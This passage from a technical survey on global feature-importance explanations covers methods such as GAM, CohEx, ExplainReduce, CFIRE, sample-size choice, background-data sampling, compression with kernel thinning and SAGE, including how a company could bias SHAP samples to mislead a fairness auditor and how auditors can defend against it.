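where $w_i$ is feature $i$'s share in explanation $\pi$ multiplied by its share in $\sigma$. For the two medoids above, $w_A = 0.93 \times 0.05 \approx 0.05$ and $w_B = 0.07 \times 0.95 \approx 0.07$, so the distance is about 0.003. For two nearly identical explanations, $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.49, 0.51)$, both weights are about 0.25 and the distance is 0.06, twenty times as large. The other distance that Ibrahim and colleagues propose has the same flaw. It probably did little harm here, because most points clearly favoured one feature. But explanations that rank the features in the same order have a distance of zero, however different their shares.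 With only two features, any member of a group that agrees on the order could therefore be its medoid, and the 0.93 may not be typical.

Taking absolute values also loses the direction of each effect. In the product model $x_1 x_2$, every point has rescaled attributions of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so GAM would find one group and miss the reversal that clustering signed attributions reveals.

The user has to choose the number of groups. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using the silhouette score, which is high when points are close to their own group and far from the next nearest group. On measurements of three iris species, the score was 0.65 for two groups, 0.95 for three and 0.78 for four. For 1,000 mushrooms that a network classified as poisonous or edible, GAM produced three groups, but on average eight of the top ten features were the same in all three, so a single ranking would have been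 almost as informative.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM's fidelity to the network indirectly on the mushroom data, by comparing its top ten features with those of a separate tree-based model. About seven matched. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, since two equally accurate models can rely on different features. They also asked 55 credit modelling practitioners whether GAM or submodular pick gave them a more intuitive way to improve a model. The answers split almost equally between GAM, submodular pick and no preference.

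### Recomputing explanations within each group

A cohort is a group of data points that share one explanation. Cavus and colleagues average SHAP values over cohorts that the analyst chooses in advance, such as one player's shots. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CohEx* that such averages depend on how the model behaves outside the cohort, because the background data include points from outside it.

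In the earlier example of the model with a switch, $b$ got a quarter of the credit for an output that came entirely from $a$, because one of the two background rows had $s = 1$. If the cohort contains only inputs with $s = -1$ and the background rows are drawn from it, $b$ gets no credit.

This creates a circular problem, since the explanations depend on the cohorts and good cohorts depend on the explanations. CohEx alternates between the two:

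1. Pick $k$ data points at random as centres and assign every point to the nearest one.
2. Explain every point again, using only its own cohort as background.
3. Average the explanations in each cohort.
4. Choose new centres that make the explanations within each cohort more alike, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when several rounds bring no improvement. Then start again from new random centres, and keep the best result of all the runs.

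The quantity it tries to reduce is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in X_j} \lVert \omega(X_j, x) - e_j \rVert^2,$$

plus a penalty for having more cohorts than the user asked for. Here $X_j$ is cohort $j$, $\omega(X_j, x)$ is the explanation of $x$ with that cohort as background, and $e_j$ is the cohort's average explanation.

Recomputing makes CohEx very slow. Five runs of 20 rounds each would explain every point 100 times. The bank with a million loan applications would need 230 days of computing instead of 2.3, with the same number of background rows.

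The formula measures how similar the explanations in a cohort are, not how well they match the model. Meng and colleagues report that CohEx does better than existing methods on a set of measures that includes this one, but CohEx has an advantage on this measure because it minimises it directly. A cohort can also score extremely well when its explanations contain almost no information. If the applicants in a cohort are nearly identical, each one barely differs from the background, so all the attributions are close to zero and therefore close to one another. The penalty on the number of cohorts limits this problem but does not remove it.

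In a more revealing test, Meng and colleagues replace the model with one that behaves the same inside the cohort but gives random outputs for some inputs outside it. A good cohort explanation should barely change.

A feature that is constant within a cohort receives no attribution. In the switch example, $s$ would score zero even though it determines which rule applies, so readers would have to learn about it from the cohort's definition. CohEx defines cohorts by their nearest centre, which is harder to read than a condition such as "$s$ is negative". The nearest centre can also depend on columns the model doesn't use. In the earlier example with 30 yes/no features, two centres would separate the two rules cleanly only if they differed in the switch and in little else.

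### Checking clusters by refitting

Clusters can also come from noise in the local explanations. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, test for this by fitting the local models many times with small random changes. For each new case, their method fits a sparse linear model to the real outcomes in the training data, giving more weight to rows for which the black box predicts a similar outcome. It also adds the black box's prediction for the new case as an extra data point. The linear model then makes the final prediction in place of the black box.

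To find subgroups, Craig and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Add random noise to the fitting problem and refit the local models for all cases. Do this 100 times.
2. After each refit, sort the cases into $k$ clusters by their coefficients.
3. For every two cases, count how often they landed in the same cluster.
4. Cluster the cases once more, using these counts as the measure of similarity.

Two patients who share a cluster in 97 of the 100 refits have a similarity of 0.97 and will almost certainly end up in the same final cluster. The final step averages out chance variation between fits, but it does not remove unstable clusters. A patient who moves between clusters from one refit to the next still gets a final cluster, so an analyst should look at how often patients shared a cluster as well as the final labels.

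Craig and colleagues used the method to predict the activity of the gene BRCA1 in breast tumours from 17,322 other genes. They trained on 321 patients and tested on 215. The local models explained 67% of the variation in the test data, about the same as the black box, while a single linear model explained 58%. The final clustering had five groups. The gene FAM107A mattered mainly in one group and KLF14 mainly in another, and the single linear model used neither. The details were uncertain, because the typical local model used 94 genes and only about 15 of those appeared in more than 90% of refits.

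Across 17 other datasets, with the pretrained model TabPFN as the black box, the local models achieved a median of 94% of TabPFN's improvement over a single linear model. Craig and colleagues measured accuracy against real outcomes, so the results are good evidence that the local models predict well, but not that they use the same features as the black box. In the breast cancer example, the features could not have fully matched, because the black box had only 500 of the genes as inputs.

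The definition of similarity also limits which subgroups the method can find. Two patients with the same predicted outcome get the same weights on the training data, even if the black box computed the two predictions in different ways, so their local models are usually similar. The clusters therefore tend to group cases by predicted value. In a fuel economy dataset, for example, the number of cylinders mattered in the cluster of the least efficient cars, and engine displacement mattered in the cluster of the most efficient ones.

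The refits leave the black box unchanged, so they do not test for the changes in feature rankings that Caraker and colleagues found after retraining.

### Replacing hundreds of local models with a few

The linear model that LIME fits around one point can also predict the output for other points. If it predicts many of them well, most of the other local models are redundant. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses this to reduce a large set of local models to a handful, called proxies. Submodular pick chooses explanations to cover the important features, whereas ExplainReduce chooses them to predict, together, as many data points as possible.

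Let $g_i$ be local model $i$ and $\ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j))$ its error at point $x_j$, measured against the output of the original model $f$. For a chosen set $S$ of $k$ local models, ExplainReduce uses two scores:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{ j : \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)) \le \varepsilon \Big\}\Big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)).$$

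The coverage $C(S)$ is the share of points that at least one chosen model predicts within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The loss $\mathcal{L}(S)$ is the average, over all points, of the lowest error that any chosen model has at that point. The user can maximise coverage, minimise loss, or maximise an equal mix of coverage and the relative reduction in loss.

Suppose the original model is $f(x) = |x|$ and the data points are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The local models are $-x$ for the negative points, $x$ for the positive ones, and a flat line at 0 for the point in the middle. Their squared errors are:

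| Local model | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Points predicted exactly | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| $x$ | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

With $k = 2$, the best choice is $-x$ and $x$, which together predict every point exactly. Averaging their slopes would give zero, which is wrong everywhere except in the middle.

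Finding the best set is NP-hard, so ExplainReduce adds one model at a time, using the same greedy approach as submodular pick. When it maximises coverage, it takes $-x$ or $x$ first and then the other, which is optimal. When it minimises loss, it starts with the flat line, because that has the lowest average error on its own. Adding either slope then leaves an average error of 1, while the best pair leaves none. The 63% guarantee for submodular pick also holds here, both for coverage and for the reduction in loss from a fixed starting point. In the experiments, the greedy approach came much closer to the optimum than this guarantee requires.

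Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on 12 datasets with several local methods. They measured fidelity as the average error against the original model's predictions on held-out data. In many cases, five proxies matched or beat the full set of 500 local models they came from, and adding more helped little. The proxies also did better than the same number of local models picked at random. Five proxies can beat the full set probably because ExplainReduce picks local models that predict many points well, while an ordinary local model may fit only the points near it.

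However, the full set of local models can be an easy standard to match. On the Adult dataset of census records, one linear model for the whole dataset had a lower average error on held-out data than any of the full sets of local linear models. But the single model was within the error tolerance for only about 60% of the points, fewer than the local models covered.

Explaining a new input also requires a rule for choosing its proxy. In the experiments, each new input gets the proxy that best suits the most similar training point. Like prototype selection, this fails when the model treats similar inputs differently. Seppäläinen and colleagues also point out that ExplainReduce ignores where the points lie. One proxy may therefore serve points scattered across the dataset, with no simple description of when it applies.

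ExplainReduce can work from local explanations of a sample of points. Fidelity stopped improving well before the starting set included the whole dataset, so Seppäläinen and colleagues chose a random sample of 500 explanations. For the bank, at 200,000 queries per explanation, this sample would take 100 million queries and 100 seconds, compared with 2.3 days to explain every application. Checking the proxies against all million applications would take one more query per application.

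That last check is worth the small amount of extra computation. If the random sample misses a rare pattern, no proxy will describe it, but the applications with that pattern will show up as uncovered points if the proxies predict them badly. An analyst can then explain some of these applications and run the reduction again.

### Merging rules in pairs

Rules are easier to read than linear models, and their conditions show where they apply. GLocalX, which Setzu and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds a global set of rules by merging local ones. It starts with a rule for each explained point, usually from the local method LORE. It then measures how much the rule sets overlap in the data points they cover, and tries to merge the most similar pair. It keeps the merged set if this improves a score that rewards agreement with the model and penalises complexity. Otherwise it tries the next pair,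 and it stops when no merge improves the score.

Suppose one rule rejects applicants with an income below 20 and a debt above 5, both in thousands. Another rejects applicants under 30 years old with an income between 10 and 30 and a debt above 8. Because both rules reject, GLocalX can merge them by combining their income and debt ranges and dropping the condition on age. The new rule rejects anyone with an income below 30 and a debt above 5. It is shorter than the original pair, but it also rejects a 50-year-old with an income of 25 and a debt of 6, whom neither original rule covered. GLocalX relies on the score to detect such mistakes, which is possible only if the data include similar applicants.

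If two overlapping rules give opposite decisions, GLocalX trims one of them so that only the other covers the overlap. For example, a rule that approves incomes between 25 and 60 would conflict with the merged rule on incomes between 25 and 30.

GLocalX works only for classifiers whose local explanations are rules. In a comparison on the Adult dataset, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that GLocalX took hundreds or thousands of seconds, while ExplainReduce took a few seconds and was about as faithful. They caution that the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better, because the local rules predicted so poorly that every method could match the full set of rules with very few of them.

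### Building new rules from attributions

CFIRE also produces rules, but it starts from ordinary attributions. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, use the attributions only to decide which features belong together in a rule, and take the limits of the rule from the data. For each class that the model predicts, the method works like this:

1. Explain every data point that the model puts in the class. Keep the features that receive more than 1% of the total absolute attribution.
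2. Find sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of these points.
3. For each set, take the points that support it and draw the smallest box around them. A box is a range for each feature, such as an age of 30 to 45 and an income of 20 to 35. If it also contains points from other classes, a decision tree divides it into smaller boxes.
4. Choose a small number of boxes that together cover the class, using a greedy algorithm.

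Step 2 could produce a huge number of sets, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent. CFIRE therefore keeps only closed sets, which cannot gain a feature without losing some of the points that support them. Suppose six explanations mark the features $bce$, $abde$, $abde$, $abce$, $abcde$ and $bcd$ as important. The set $bde$ appears in three of them, but always together with $a$, so CFIRE drops it and keeps $abde$. Of the 19 sets that appear in at least half of these explanations, only 7 are closed.

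Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They trained many networks because a method may explain one network well and another badly. CFIRE explained between 36 and 1,975 points per dataset, using Kernel SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients in turn, and kept whichever rules best matched the network on those points.

They measured fidelity on new data by comparing the rules' predictions with the network's. Their main score, F1, combines how often the rules are right with how many points they cover. The baselines were CEGA, which also finds rules from sets of important features, and a greedy selection of Anchor rules. With the same number of rules as CFIRE, Anchor had a lower F1 on 13 of the 14 datasets. With as many rules as it needed to cover the data, Anchor did better than CFIRE on eight datasets, worse on five and equally well on one, but it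 usually needed many more rules. On a dataset about home loan applicants, Anchor used an average of 68 rules and had an F1 of 0.89, while CFIRE used an average of 14 and had an F1 of 0.86.

CFIRE also covered every class much more reliably. It left at least one class without a rule of better-than-chance precision for 13 of the 700 networks. Anchor did so for 564 networks when limited to the same number of rules as CFIRE, and for 65 when it had no limit.

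CFIRE was also much faster than Anchor on a spam dataset with 57 features. It took 192 seconds to explain 921 emails with all three local methods and extract candidate rules, while Anchor took over two hours. CFIRE was fast partly because it used only 300 altered inputs per explanation for both Kernel SHAP and LIME, and a single background row. The SHAP package's default for this many features would be 2,162 altered inputs. Using fewer makes the attributions rougher, but this may matter less here than in a ranking, because CFIRE only uses them to decide which features are important.

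The rules can leave gaps and contradict one another. For a network that predicts whether someone will donate blood, CFIRE's rule for "no" covers people who have given between 250 and 4,250 millilitres in total. Its rule for "yes" covers people who last donated one to four months ago and have given between 1,250 and 8,500 millilitres. Someone who has given 2,000 millilitres and last donated three months ago satisfies both rules, so CFIRE uses the one that was more accurate on the explained points. Someone who has given 5,000 millilitres and last donated ten months ago satisfies neither. Gaps are a particular problem when there are more than two classes. On a dataset of wines, the rules were right 85% of the time when they applied, but the F1 was only 0.66.

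Rules can also predict the network's outputs well without reflecting the local explanations they were built from. For one breast cancer dataset, CFIRE's rules based on LIME had an F1 of 0.82. But on average, only 31% of the features in the rules that applied to a patient were ones LIME had marked as important for that patient.

The choice of local method can also change the global explanation. For the same blood donation network, the rules from LIME use the amount donated and the time since the last donation. The rules from integrated gradients also use the time since the first donation, and they use the time since the last donation to predict "no" instead of "yes". The two sets of rules have almost the same precision, 0.91 and 0.90, so comparing predictions cannot show whether the network relies on the time since the first donation.

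## Explaining a sample instead of the whole dataset

ExplainReduce found good proxies from 500 randomly chosen explanations. Sampling works at least as well for global scores such as the mean absolute SHAP value, because an average over a random sample is usually close to the average over the whole dataset. An analyst can sample the foreground points, which reduces $n$ in the cost formula, or the background rows, which reduces $m$. Explaining more foreground points reduces the error from sampling them, but it does not correct the distortion that a small background sample causes in every explanation.

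### How many points to explain

The typical error of an average over $n$ randomly chosen points is its standard error,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the individual values. As with coalitions, halving the error takes four times as many points.

Suppose two features of the bank's loan model have mean absolute SHAP values of 0.050 and 0.048 over all million applications. The difference between their absolute attributions has a standard deviation of 0.08 across applications. In a sample of 400 applications, the standard error of the average difference is $0.08/20 = 0.004$, twice the gap of 0.002, so the sample would put the two features in the wrong order about 31% of the time. With 10,000 applications, the standard error is 0.0008, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors and the order would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Explaining 10,000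 applications takes 2 billion queries, or 33 minutes at a million queries a second, compared with 2.3 days for the full million.

The size of the dataset hardly affects the accuracy of a sample estimate. Sampling $n$ of $N$ points without replacement multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 - n/N}$, which is 0.995 for 10,000 applications out of a million. A sample of 10,000 would be almost as accurate for a hundred million applications.

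Variation in the attributions matters far more. An earlier example compared a feature with an attribution of 0.1 for everyone and a feature with an attribution of 10 for one person in a hundred. Both have a score of 0.1. A single explanation gives the constant feature's exact score. The other feature's attributions have a standard deviation of about 1, so even a sample of 400 points leaves a standard error of about 0.05, half the score.

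The loan example uses the standard deviation of the difference because both features' attributions come from the same applications. If each feature's absolute attributions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.68, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.08. Treating them as uncorrelated would give 0.14 and make the ranking look less certain than it is.

A full ranking of 50 features involves 1,225 such comparisons, and some pairs will look clearly separated by chance. The usual correction requires stronger evidence for every pair, which makes it hard to confirm anything. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, propose a test that works down from the top. It checks whether the top feature's score is significantly higher than every other score, then does the same for the second feature against those below it, and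 stops at the first failure. If it confirms five ranks at the 10% level, all five are correct with a probability of at least 90%. The test needs no separate correction for the number of pairs because the calculation already accounts for the top feature having been picked for its high score.

For two features with equally precise scores, this reduces to an ordinary two-sided test. In the loan example, the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the two true scores were equal) would be 0.62 with 400 applications and 0.01 with 10,000, using the standard error of the difference. But the test assumes that the scores are independent. With the correlated attributions above, that assumption raises the second p-value to 0.16, so the test would not confirm the ranking. Goldwasser and Hooker found their tests somewhat conservative in practice. For features whose attributions tend to move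 in opposite directions, the assumption could instead make the p-value too low.

All of this assumes that the local attributions are exact. If Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of coalitions, the noise inflates the mean absolute value. For example, if a feature's true SHAP value is zero everywhere but its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.01, its score will be about 0.008. Explaining more foreground points makes this score more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Using more coalitions per point reduces the bias, but with a fixed number of model queries, that means explaining fewer points.

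Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, study a harder version of this problem, in which a scientist wants to know how much a feature matters for the real outcome rather than for one fitted model. The true relationship between features and outcome is unknown, so the fitted model's errors carry over into the SHAP values. Averaging the absolute values of these SHAP values gives a biased score, and an ordinary confidence interval around it can be wrong even in large samples. Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that cancel the main part of the bias. They also replace the absolute value, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the dataset grows. They report that no earlier method gave confidence intervals for this score. An analyst who only wants to describe the bank's existing model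 doesn't need to correct for the fitted model's errors.

### A sample-size formula from surveys

Bachmann, in *Efficient XAI*, proposes choosing the number of points with Slovin's formula, a rule from survey research:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + N e^2},$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $e$ is the margin of error. The appeal is that the analyst needs to know nothing about the data except its size. But that is also the weakness of the formula, since the right sample size depends on how much the attributions vary and how close the scores are.

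Tejada and Punzalan (2012), in *On the Misuse of Slovin's Formula*, show that the rule applies only to estimating a proportion with 95% confidence, and that it is optimal only when the proportion is near one half. The standard error is then about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or $1/\sqrt{n}$. Setting this margin equal to $e$ and adjusting for population size gives the formula. In a textbook example that Tejada and Punzalan criticise, a researcher surveying a school of 5,000 students with a 5% margin gets a sample of 370. MathWorld's *Slovin's Formula* calls the rule ad hoc and notes that the definition of $e$ is imprecise.

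A mean absolute SHAP value is not a proportion, so a 5% margin has no clear meaning for it. With $e = 0.05$, the formula never gives a sample of more than 400 points, however large the dataset, and 400 points were far too few to rank the two loan features. With $e = 0.01$, it gives 9,901 points for the bank's dataset, which would be enough, but only by coincidence.

Bachmann tested the formula on synthetic datasets with different kinds of features and targets. SHAP values were more stable for categorical features and for features without a skewed distribution, but varied more when the target was highly skewed. The method worked less well when the sample was below 5% of the dataset. With a 5% margin of error, the formula gives a sample that small for any dataset with more than 7,600 points, which includes most datasets where sampling is worthwhile.

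The 5% limit is probably not a general rule. In sampling theory, the number of points determines the error, and their share of the dataset has almost no effect when that share is small. For the bank, 5% would be 50,000 applications, five times as many as it needed to tell the close pair of features apart. An analyst is better off explaining a few hundred points, estimating $\sigma$ from them, and calculating how many more are needed to separate the features that matter.

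### Sampling until the scores settle

Adaptive sampling automates this by adding points until the scores stop changing. An Oracle patent application by Plassmann, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024), *Adaptive Sampling to Compute Global Feature Explanations with Shapley Values*, describes one version:

1. Explain two separate samples of the same size, such as 100 points each, and compute the global scores from each.
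2. Subtract one list of scores from the other, and divide the length of the difference (the square root of the sum of its squares) by the length of the first list.
3. If the result is below a threshold, such as 1%, stop.
4. Otherwise, combine the scores so far, explain a new sample twice as large as the last one, and compare its scores with the combined ones.

The samples contain 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800 points, so each new sample is as large as all the earlier ones together. The method keeps the explanations it has already computed. In tests on twelve datasets with a 1% threshold, it stopped after explaining 0.7% of one large dataset. On small datasets it explained every point, which took about as long as doing so from the start.

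The threshold is relative to the length of the whole list of scores, which depends mostly on the largest scores. Suppose the loan model has a third feature with a score of 0.5. The list (0.5, 0.050, 0.048) has a length of about 0.505, so a 1% threshold allows a difference of about 0.005, more than twice the gap between the two close features. The method could stop before it has determined which of the two ranks higher.

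Two samples can also agree by luck. Plassmann and colleagues suggest explaining one more sample after the method stops, perhaps with a stricter threshold. They also allow the method to read the dataset in order, starting with the first 1,000 rows. This is risky if the file is sorted, for example by date or branch, because neighbouring samples would agree with each other but not with the rest of the data.

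Stopping as soon as a ranking looks significant makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when run once, but with ten equally spaced checks on a growing sample, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each batch, the test divides the likelihood of the data under the best explanation in which the higher-scoring feature really is more important by the likelihood under the best one in which it isn't. Sampling continues until this ratio crosses one of two limits. With a 10% chance of wrongly confirming a ranking and a 20% chance of missing a real one, the limits are $0.8/0.1 = 8$ and $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$.

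Ranking features with close scores takes a large sample under any stopping rule. If the gap between the two loan features were 0.001 instead of 0.002, the same confidence would take 40,000 applications instead of 10,000, and if the scores were equal, no sample would settle their order. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) therefore ranks only the $k$ most important features, which avoids ordering dozens of unimportant ones with nearly equal scores, and it assumes that there are no ties among the top $k$.

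### The background sample

Many users sample the background data without noticing. Several explainers in the SHAP package pick 100 rows at random when the user supplies more than 100, as Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*.

SHAP values in a linear model depend on the background only through each feature's average. If a feature has a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, its average over 100 background rows is typically off by 0.1, which shifts every attribution in that feature's column of the explanation matrix by 0.1 in the same direction. The signed mean also shifts by 0.1, however many points the analyst explains. The mean absolute value is less sensitive. For a normally distributed feature, it rises only from 0.798 to 0.802, because some attributions grow in size while others shrink, and the changes nearly cancel.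 The cancellation is weaker for skewed features.

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the problem on records of 44,918 intensive care admissions, using a small neural network that predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. They set aside 13,476 admissions as the foreground and drew background rows from the rest. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random samples and explained the whole foreground with each. Because the foreground never changed, differences between runs came from the background.

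Both the SHAP values and the rankings varied. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the absolute SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. Theory predicts a factor of about 10.

To compare two rankings of the 21 variables, Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters. For each quarter, they measured agreement by dividing the number of variables that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either.

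| Background rows | Top quarter | Second | Third | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

If a quarter of the ranking has five variables and two rankings differ on one of them, their score is $4/6 \approx 0.67$. An average of 0.90 therefore means that roughly three in ten pairs of rankings disagreed about one of the top five variables. The exact order was much less stable. Yuan and colleagues also scored how often the same two variables appeared next to each other in the same order. Even with 1,000 rows, that score implied that more than 25% of the comparisons had no such pair in common in the second quarter of the ranking.

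The middle ranks were the least stable, probably because the scores there are close together. Bachmann reports that SHAP values of mid-ranked features were the most stable under foreground sampling, while extreme values fluctuated more. Both findings can be right because a large score can vary a lot without changing rank if the neighbouring scores are far away.

Yuan and colleagues used one dataset and one network, so their numbers are a rough guide at best. They recommend using as large a background dataset as computing resources allow, and doing a trial run with 100 rows to estimate the computation required. Repeating that trial with two or three different samples of 100 rows would show how much the ranking depends on which rows are drawn.

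The composition of the sample matters as well as its size. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) uses the same hospital database, in which about 8.8% of the explained admissions ended in death, and reports that representing the two outcomes more evenly changes the importance ranking. This effect is separate from random error. Comparing a patient with the hospital's usual patients, most of whom survived, means something different from comparing the patient with a group in which half died, so an analyst should choose between them deliberately.

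### Compress then explain

A random sample can waste rows on near duplicates. If a column contains the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, two rows drawn at random have the same value a third of the time, and their average is then 0 or 1 instead of ½. Picking one row with a 0 and one with a 1 always gives the right average. Baniecki and colleagues apply this idea to whole datasets. Their approach, called "compress then explain", selects a small set of rows that resembles the full data, then runs SHAP or another explanation method on it.

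They measure the resemblance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which ProtoDash also uses to pick prototypes for human readers. The discrepancy is the largest difference between a function's average over the full data and its average over the small set, among all functions of the inputs that vary smoothly enough. If it is low, the small set gives nearly the right average for all of these functions. SHAP uses averages of this kind to compute $v(S)$.

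Baniecki and colleagues minimise the discrepancy with kernel thinning, an algorithm by Dwivedi and Mackey. It splits the data in half by going through it in pairs and sending one point of each pair to each half, favouring the assignment that keeps the halves similar. It repeats this until the sets are small enough, keeps the best one, and swaps individual points where that improves the match. The fast version they use, COMPRESS++, reduces $n$ points to about $\sqrt{n}$ in time that grows only slightly faster than $n$. It compressed 20,000 points to 128 in less than a second, and it does not query the model.

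Two bounds link the discrepancy $D$ to the estimation error:

$$\big|v_{\text{full}}(S) - v_{\text{small}}(S)\big| \le C_f\, D, \qquad \big\lVert G_{\text{full}} - G_{\text{small}} \big\rVert \le C_g\, D.$$

The left bound applies to a compressed background, where $C_f$ is the largest absolute value of the model's output. The right bound applies to a compressed foreground, where $G$ is the average of the local explanations and $C_g$ is the greatest length of any local explanation. In both proofs, the error is the integral of a function multiplied by the difference between the two data distributions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this integral by the size of the function times the size of the difference. The step that introduces $C_f$ or $C_g$ requires the feature space to have a volume of at most 1, which holds if every feature lies between 0 and 1.

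These worst-case bounds are too loose to show how accurate a particular explanation is. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is 0.05, the bound allows an error of 0.05 in $v(S)$, which is as large as the entire score of either loan feature. The bounds explain why reducing the discrepancy should help, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

In the main tests, Baniecki and colleagues explained neural networks on five tabular datasets with SHAP and SAGE. They compared each estimate with the same explanation computed on the full validation data and repeated every run 33 times. Compression reduced the mean absolute error by 20–45% compared with random samples of the same size, and the error varied about half as much between runs. For Kernel SHAP, the reduction was 38–40% on four of the datasets. On three image datasets, where they used a gradient-based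 method, the reduction was 21–40%.

Across 48 datasets, compression often matched the error of random samples two to three times as large. This is consistent with the 40% reduction in error, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the same reduction would take $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many random rows. On census data, Kernel SHAP took 30 minutes for about 9,000 points with 128 background rows. Compressing the sample adds a second of work, while matching its accuracy with 256 or 384 random rows would add half an hour or more.

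Baniecki and colleagues also tried k-medoids, a clustering method, but it often gave larger errors than compression because its points did not consistently match the distribution of the data better than a random sample. Cluster centres tend to sit in the middle of groups, so they work as typical examples but lose some of the spread that an average depends on.

Compression has several limits:

- **Categorical features.** Kernel thinning needs distances between points, and there is no obvious distance between, say, two occupations. Baniecki and colleagues replaced each category with its average outcome in some of the tests. They suggest that a user could do so only for the compression, or leave these columns out of it. Either way, the compressed set may misrepresent a category that the model treats in a special way.
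- **Foreground points.** When they compressed the foreground as well as the background for SAGE, the average gain over random sampling was smaller. SAGE also depends on the true outcomes, which the compression ignores. They suggest a version that takes the outcomes into account.
- **Rare patterns.** A set of 128 rows has little room for a pattern that affects one row in a thousand. The model may also change abruptly at some value of a feature, and the discrepancy says little about averages of functions with sudden jumps.

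A compressed set also has no simple error bar, because the formula $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ assumes independent random draws and kernel thinning chooses points that complement one another. An analyst who needs to know whether 0.050 is really above 0.048 can repeat the compression with different random seeds, or use a larger random sample and the ordinary formula.

### Samples chosen to mislead

Someone who controls the sample can also choose it to produce a particular explanation. Laberge and colleagues consider a company whose model gives better outcomes to one group than to another. The company tells an auditor that other, legitimate features explain the gap. The auditor checks this by computing SHAP values with the disadvantaged group as foreground and the other group as background, and averaging them. The averages sum to the difference in average output between the groups, so they divide the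 gap among the features. A large share for gender would mean the model uses gender directly.

The auditor can query the model but, for privacy reasons, sees only a sample of each group's records, which the company selects. The company samples the foreground at random but biases the background sample towards rows that make the sensitive feature look unimportant, while keeping the model's outputs on that sample close to those on the full group. The model stays the same, every row is real, and the auditor can reproduce the misleading result with standard software.

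Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks on four public datasets, with 200 points in each sample. The median attack reduced the attribution of the sensitive feature by about 90% on two datasets and by about 50% on the other two. In one example with census data, gender went from having the most negative attribution to having the sixth most negative.

The auditor has the model's outputs for everyone and uses two statistical tests to compare them with the outputs on the sample. On honest samples, the tests raised false alarms at most 5% of the time, as designed, but they consistently failed to detect the manipulation. The earlier model with a switch shows how this can happen. Both of its background rows gave an output of 0, so a test on outputs could not tell them apart, but the attribution of $b$ was 0 or 2 depending on which row was kept.

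The best defence is for the auditor to draw the sample. If the records must stay with the company, the company can commit to a full list of them before the auditor picks row numbers at random. The auditor should also repeat the calculation on several independent samples, since results from honestly drawn samples should vary only by about their standard error. If the auditor can see the full dataset's columns, comparing them with the sample's would catch some manipulations that don't show up in the outputs, though a determined company could try to match the columns too.

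Larger samples make it harder to mislead an auditor by drawing many random samples and reporting the most convenient one. Laberge and colleagues found this much less effective than biased selection, because the results of random samples cluster around the true value, and more tightly as the samples grow. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that compression could reduce both risks, since its results vary less from run to run. But this protects the auditor only if the auditor runs the compression or can repeat it on the full data, because a company that compresses its records in private could still hand over different rows.

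## Estimating the global score without finishing any local explanation

An analyst who explains 10,000 sampled loan applications still has to finish 10,000 local explanations, even if nobody reads them. If only the average matters, each explanation can be very rough, as long as the errors cancel. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, uses only one sample for each data point it draws. This works because a SAGE score is a plain average over data points. The same shortcut fails for the mean absolute SHAP value because it drops signs before averaging, which keeps the errors from canceling.

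### Importance as a drop in prediction error

SAGE starts from the model's loss $\ell$, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared error. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The value of a coalition is the amount by which knowing it reduces the average loss:

$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\emptyset, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(x), y)\big],$$

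where $y$ is the true outcome and $f_\emptyset$ is the model's average output over the dataset. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game. The SAGE values of all the features add up to the total reduction in loss that the full model achieves.

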